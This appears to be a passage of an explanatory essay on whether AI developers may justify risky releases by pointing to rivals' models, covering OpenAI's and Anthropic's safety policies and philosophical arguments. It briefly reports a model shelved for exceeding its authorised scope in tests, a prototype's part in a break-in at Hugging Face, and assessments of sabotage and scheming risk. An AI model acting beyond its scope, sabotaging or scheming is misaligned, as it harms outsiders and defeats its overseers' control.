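The first condition matters most. Suppose the rival's model refuses half of all attackers and OpenAI's refuses 99%. If the refusals are independent, an attacker who tries both models gets help with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50%. If OpenAI let its refusal rate fall to 60%, its model would still refuse more attackers than the rival's, but the attacker's chance of getting help would rise to 70%. Lowering the safeguards would leave that chance unchanged only if the rival's model already helped everyone who asked.

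Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. An obvious objection is that one careless release could lower the standard at every company with a similar clause. The three conditions limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* discusses how much assurance the framework requires and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

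OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions about whether a release's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could influence an approval without OpenAI acknowledging it publicly.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said such frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models, and that companies now needed to pay more attention to risks during development (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

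### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule that applied whatever other companies did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as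 PC Gamer reported. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither case covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when outsiders most need protection.

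| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals matter | After OpenAI confirms that a rival has a dangerous system with weaker safeguards | From the start, because the promise to delay depends on them |
| Minimum standard | More protective than the rival | At least its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
| Disclosure | A public acknowledgement and supporting information | A published report comparing its models and safeguards with competitors' |
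| Who approves | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead |

The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust's approval gives people who don't profit from a release some influence over it, but the trustees don't represent the people at risk.

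Critics reply that Anthropic could have written a conditional pledge, but instead gained trust from an unconditional one and gave it up when keeping it looked like a disadvantage. Defenders point out that the old policy always allowed revisions, and that a pause that leaves the least careful company in front helps nobody. The second point is a good reason not to make an unconditional pledge, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on Anthropic's next pledge.

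Later versions soften the change slightly. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises do not cover. The company could keep to this intention without ever pausing.

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The newer threshold includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so it is hard to say which is stricter. Under both, the company that creates the risk decides what level of capability requires stronger protection.

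### A release that lowers the total

Suppose a careful developer estimates that if it withdraws, its rivals will create a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If it stays, it expects its research and example to make the rivals safer and reduce that risk to 1.5%, but its own system to add 1 percentage point, for a total of 2.5%.

In a population of 8 billion, the half-point fall in risk would save 40 million lives in expectation. But the developer's own contribution to the risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If that contribution were a yearly risk, it would be 100 times HSE's upper limit for members of the public.

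Whether the non-harm principle permits the release depends on the alternative it is compared with. The table adds a third option, in which the developer stays in business and does safety research but releases nothing dangerous. Suppose this would hold the rivals' risk to 2%.

| Alternative to releasing | Effect of the release on each person's risk | Strict version | Conditional version | Weak version |
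|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw (3%) | Down 0.5 points | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Stay without releasing (2%) | Up 0.5 points | Forbids | Permits only with adequate benefit, compensation or consent | Forbids |
| All developers refrain (0%) | Up 2.5 points | Forbids | Permits only with adequate benefit, compensation or consent | Forbids |

The strict version permits the release in the first row because it limits each person's total risk, and the release lowers that total for everyone. Someone who thinks like Nozick would instead limit what the developer itself does to people. They would forbid the release because the developer would be adding 1 percentage point of risk, even though everyone would face a 3% risk without the release and 2.5% with it.

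The second row is the most awkward for the company, because it has to show that it must release a dangerous model to make its rivals safer, not merely that it must survive. Perhaps it needs the revenue to pay for research, or perhaps nobody would listen to a laboratory without a leading model. Both claims are plausible, but they differ from the claim that withdrawal would be dangerous.

The first row also changes if some people could survive a catastrophe. Suppose the release cuts the risk from 3% to 1.8% for the half of humanity whose countries have good hospitals and secure computer networks, but raises it to 3.2% for the other half. The average is still 2.5%. The strict version now forbids the release, and the conditional version requires an adequate return for the half whose risk rises. Under the weak version, $G$ is 40 million expected deaths and $T$ is 8 million, so the release is permissible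 if $\lambda$ is 5 or less.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Bernard Williams discussed a version of the developer's defence in 1973. He described George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will do it with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to prevent others from doing.

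Few people accept the defence in general. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder is not excused by the presence of another gun shop across the road. The defence is stronger when the replacement is nearly certain, would do more harm, and cannot be stopped in a better way. George meets these conditions because Williams stipulates them in his story.

A frontier developer cannot just assume these risk figures. It may make its rivals more dangerous, because each release shows them what is possible and attracts investment to the field. If the rivals' share of the risk while the developer stays in the field were above 2 points instead of 1.5, the total would exceed 3% and withdrawing would be safer.

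The developer also has to predict how rivals would react to its withdrawal. Suppose they would either carry on, which means a 3% risk, or take the warning seriously and slow down, which means 1%. If $p$ is the chance that they carry on, withdrawing has an expected risk of

$$3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$$

Staying at 2.5% is better only if $p$ is above 75%. A company that earns billions from staying has an obvious motive to conclude that its rivals are reckless, and outsiders usually cannot check what it knows about them. The half-point advantage in the example is far smaller than the uncertainty in any real estimate of this kind.

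The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will release a harmful model by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If a release would be harmful, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Whether a release happens therefore depends on the most optimistic developer. That release also gives the others a reason to follow, even if they had judged the danger correctly.

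The defence has a further problem when every developer uses it. Suppose the total risk is 2.5% if they all release, 3% if one withdraws alone, and 0.5% if they all wait for better safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would raise the risk, but together they impose 2 percentage points of risk that they could have avoided by waiting.

Derek Parfit discussed the same structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so neither did wrong if only marginal harm counts. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, marginal risk may be the right guide for a developer that cannot influence the others, but it does not excuse the developers as a group.

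If developers care only about the total risk, each will wait once it is confident that the others will, so reliable information about one another would solve the problem. If they also want market share, each is tempted to release while the others wait, so somebody has to enforce an agreement to wait.

### Consent when almost everyone is exposed

The catastrophe in the example would threaten nearly everyone on Earth, and almost nobody has agreed to the risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that people who face a technology's risks have a claim to give or withhold consent, as patients do. Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), thinks meaningful consent to the most advanced AI is impossible, because nobody can explain to the people at risk how the systems will behave.

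Hansson took the opposite view of consent in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). A person who could refuse a public risk would decide for everybody, whereas a patient who refuses an operation decides mainly for herself. If everyone had a veto, one person could block the release and another could block the withdrawal that leaves her with a 3% risk. Ibo van de Poel (2016) would replace individual consent to experimental technologies with conditions that include approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and some influence for the people exposed.

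This is more practical, but no such body exists for AI. American voters could, through Congress, authorise American companies to release a model, but they are only about 4% of the people exposed. Children and future generations have no vote anywhere. So the case for collective approval supports Hansson's objection to individual vetoes, but it doesn't show that companies may decide on their own. An ex ante contractualist might still accept the release if it improved everyone's prospects, but she would need to know that the company's comparison was honest.

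### People who lose by waiting

Delay can also harm people, because AI may speed up the development of medicines. Somebody who dies the year before a cure arrives has lost as much as somebody killed by a misused model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared the race to build more powerful AI to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without much better medicine.

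The comparison with surgery highlights what people lose by waiting, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission. The size of the benefit also matters. If a year's delay cut the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, it would save 40 million expected lives. To match that, faster AI would have to prevent about two thirds of the roughly 60 million deaths in a normal year.

Delaying a release can make some people safer and others less safe. Suppose a year's delay lowers everyone's risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, but the delayed systems would have cut each person's risk of dying that year by a tenth. A 30-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is about 1 in 1,000, gives up a reduction of only 0.01 points by waiting and is much safer overall. An 85-year-old with a 10% risk gives up a full point and is worse off. The delay then shifts risk from the young to the old, who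 have not consented to it either.

The next model from any one company would probably achieve far less than a cut of a tenth, especially if customers can keep using the previous one. Developers who cite the benefits of AI should therefore count only the benefits that delaying the model would withhold.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers and developers.

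The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, only a group of testers could use the model for such work at first, and access for defenders would widen later. OpenAI argues that models like this should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

The limits protect people whom criminals might otherwise have attacked with the public version. But OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Hospitals and unpaid software maintainers outside the chosen group have to wait, even though they may be less able to defend themselves than the organisations inside it.

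Such a policy could also shift attacks onto organisations left out. Suppose 1,000 organisations get access and their yearly chance of a break-in falls from 10% to 4%, which prevents 60 break-ins. Some attackers then turn to 9,000 other organisations, raising their chance from 10% to 10.5%, which adds 45. Break-ins fall by 15 overall, but the weak version would permit the change only if $\lambda$ were no more than a third. OpenAI could improve this result by giving early access to organisations that maintain software everyone uses, since their fixes would protect the 9,000 as well.

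Limited access is still easier to justify than an unrestricted release, which would have given attackers the same tools. People outside the group remain exposed to anyone who defeats the safeguards and to rivals' models with similar abilities. The limits give defenders time before those models arrive, but that time helps only if they can use it.

OpenAI chose differently with its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026 it shelved the public release planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers went without an improved model and OpenAI presumably lost sales, but the people the model might have harmed by exceeding its scope were safer.

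A shelved model may still put people outside the company at risk if staff continue to train or test it. An unreleased prototype took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. But the decision shows that a leading company can hold back a model without a promise from its rivals, which is some evidence against treating every release as inevitable.

### What companies report about the remaining risk

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each way its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it relies partly on marginal risk, it must also describe its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is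 small. Without that promise, a company could tell outsiders only about the fall from 3% to 2.5% and leave out its own 1 point of risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions that the model might take on its own initiative. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. Without a number, it is hard to know how much risk outsiders bear. A reasonable person might call a chance of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 very low, but if the risk is that everyone dies, the first amounts to 80,000 expected deaths and the second to 8 million.

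OpenAI's framework requires a Safeguards Report that assesses the residual risk of severe harm. Severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fall far below the threshold. OpenAI says other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms, but readers would still need to look outside the report to learn how often OpenAI's models harm outsiders on a smaller scale.

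Altman says that OpenAI also writes safety cases before large training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. This could protect outsiders earlier than a pre-release review. But neither company's published requirements include the ethical level of the BIG argument, where a developer would have to justify how it distributes the risk. Anthropic weighs risks against benefits to the world as a whole, so its report could leave out a country that gets little of the benefit and has few defences.

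Outside reviewers can question the total, as they did with Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. The Trust has also been able to request one since April 2026. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's executives, and in some cases its board and the Trust, still decide whether to go ahead.

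### What coordinated pacing would change

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed with the general aim. He said that pacing means accepting slower progress but not stopping, and that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness.

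Suppose that in the example companies responsible for 1.2 of the rivals' 1.5 points join the careful developer in an agreement. Each waits for better safeguards, which halves the risk from its own systems:

| Source of risk | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rivals that join | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Rivals that stay out | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.5% | 1.4% |

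The companies that stay out might use the time to catch up. Their risk would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 1.4 points before the agreement made the world less safe. How likely that is depends on who they are, which is why the essay's third step matters. An agreement among American companies would do little about a foreign rival that was already close behind.

Embedded evaluators would help with the forecast. Developers currently have to guess how well their rivals guard their models. If independent evaluators inside each company could confirm that it was keeping the agreement, fewer developers would release a model early only because they feared a rival was about to.

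The agreement would also remove the careful developer's justification for releasing its model, which was that the release lowered everyone's risk while rivals were racing. If it released the model while the others kept waiting, its own share of the risk would go back up to 1 percentage point and the total would rise from 1.4% to 1.9%. The strict and weak versions of the principle would therefore both forbid the release, and the conditional version would require an adequate return for the people exposed.

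One drawback of a common pace is that the leading companies could use it to protect their position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards dated 30 November 2026, also defends competition because competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A rule about safeguards would be less open to this abuse than a limit on how many companies may build frontier models, especially if a public authority set the rule and newcomers could meet it. Even so, everyone in the example would face a 1.4% risk. The companies would be imposing 1.1 percentage points of that risk, and they would need a reason for doing so that did not depend on what their rivals might do.
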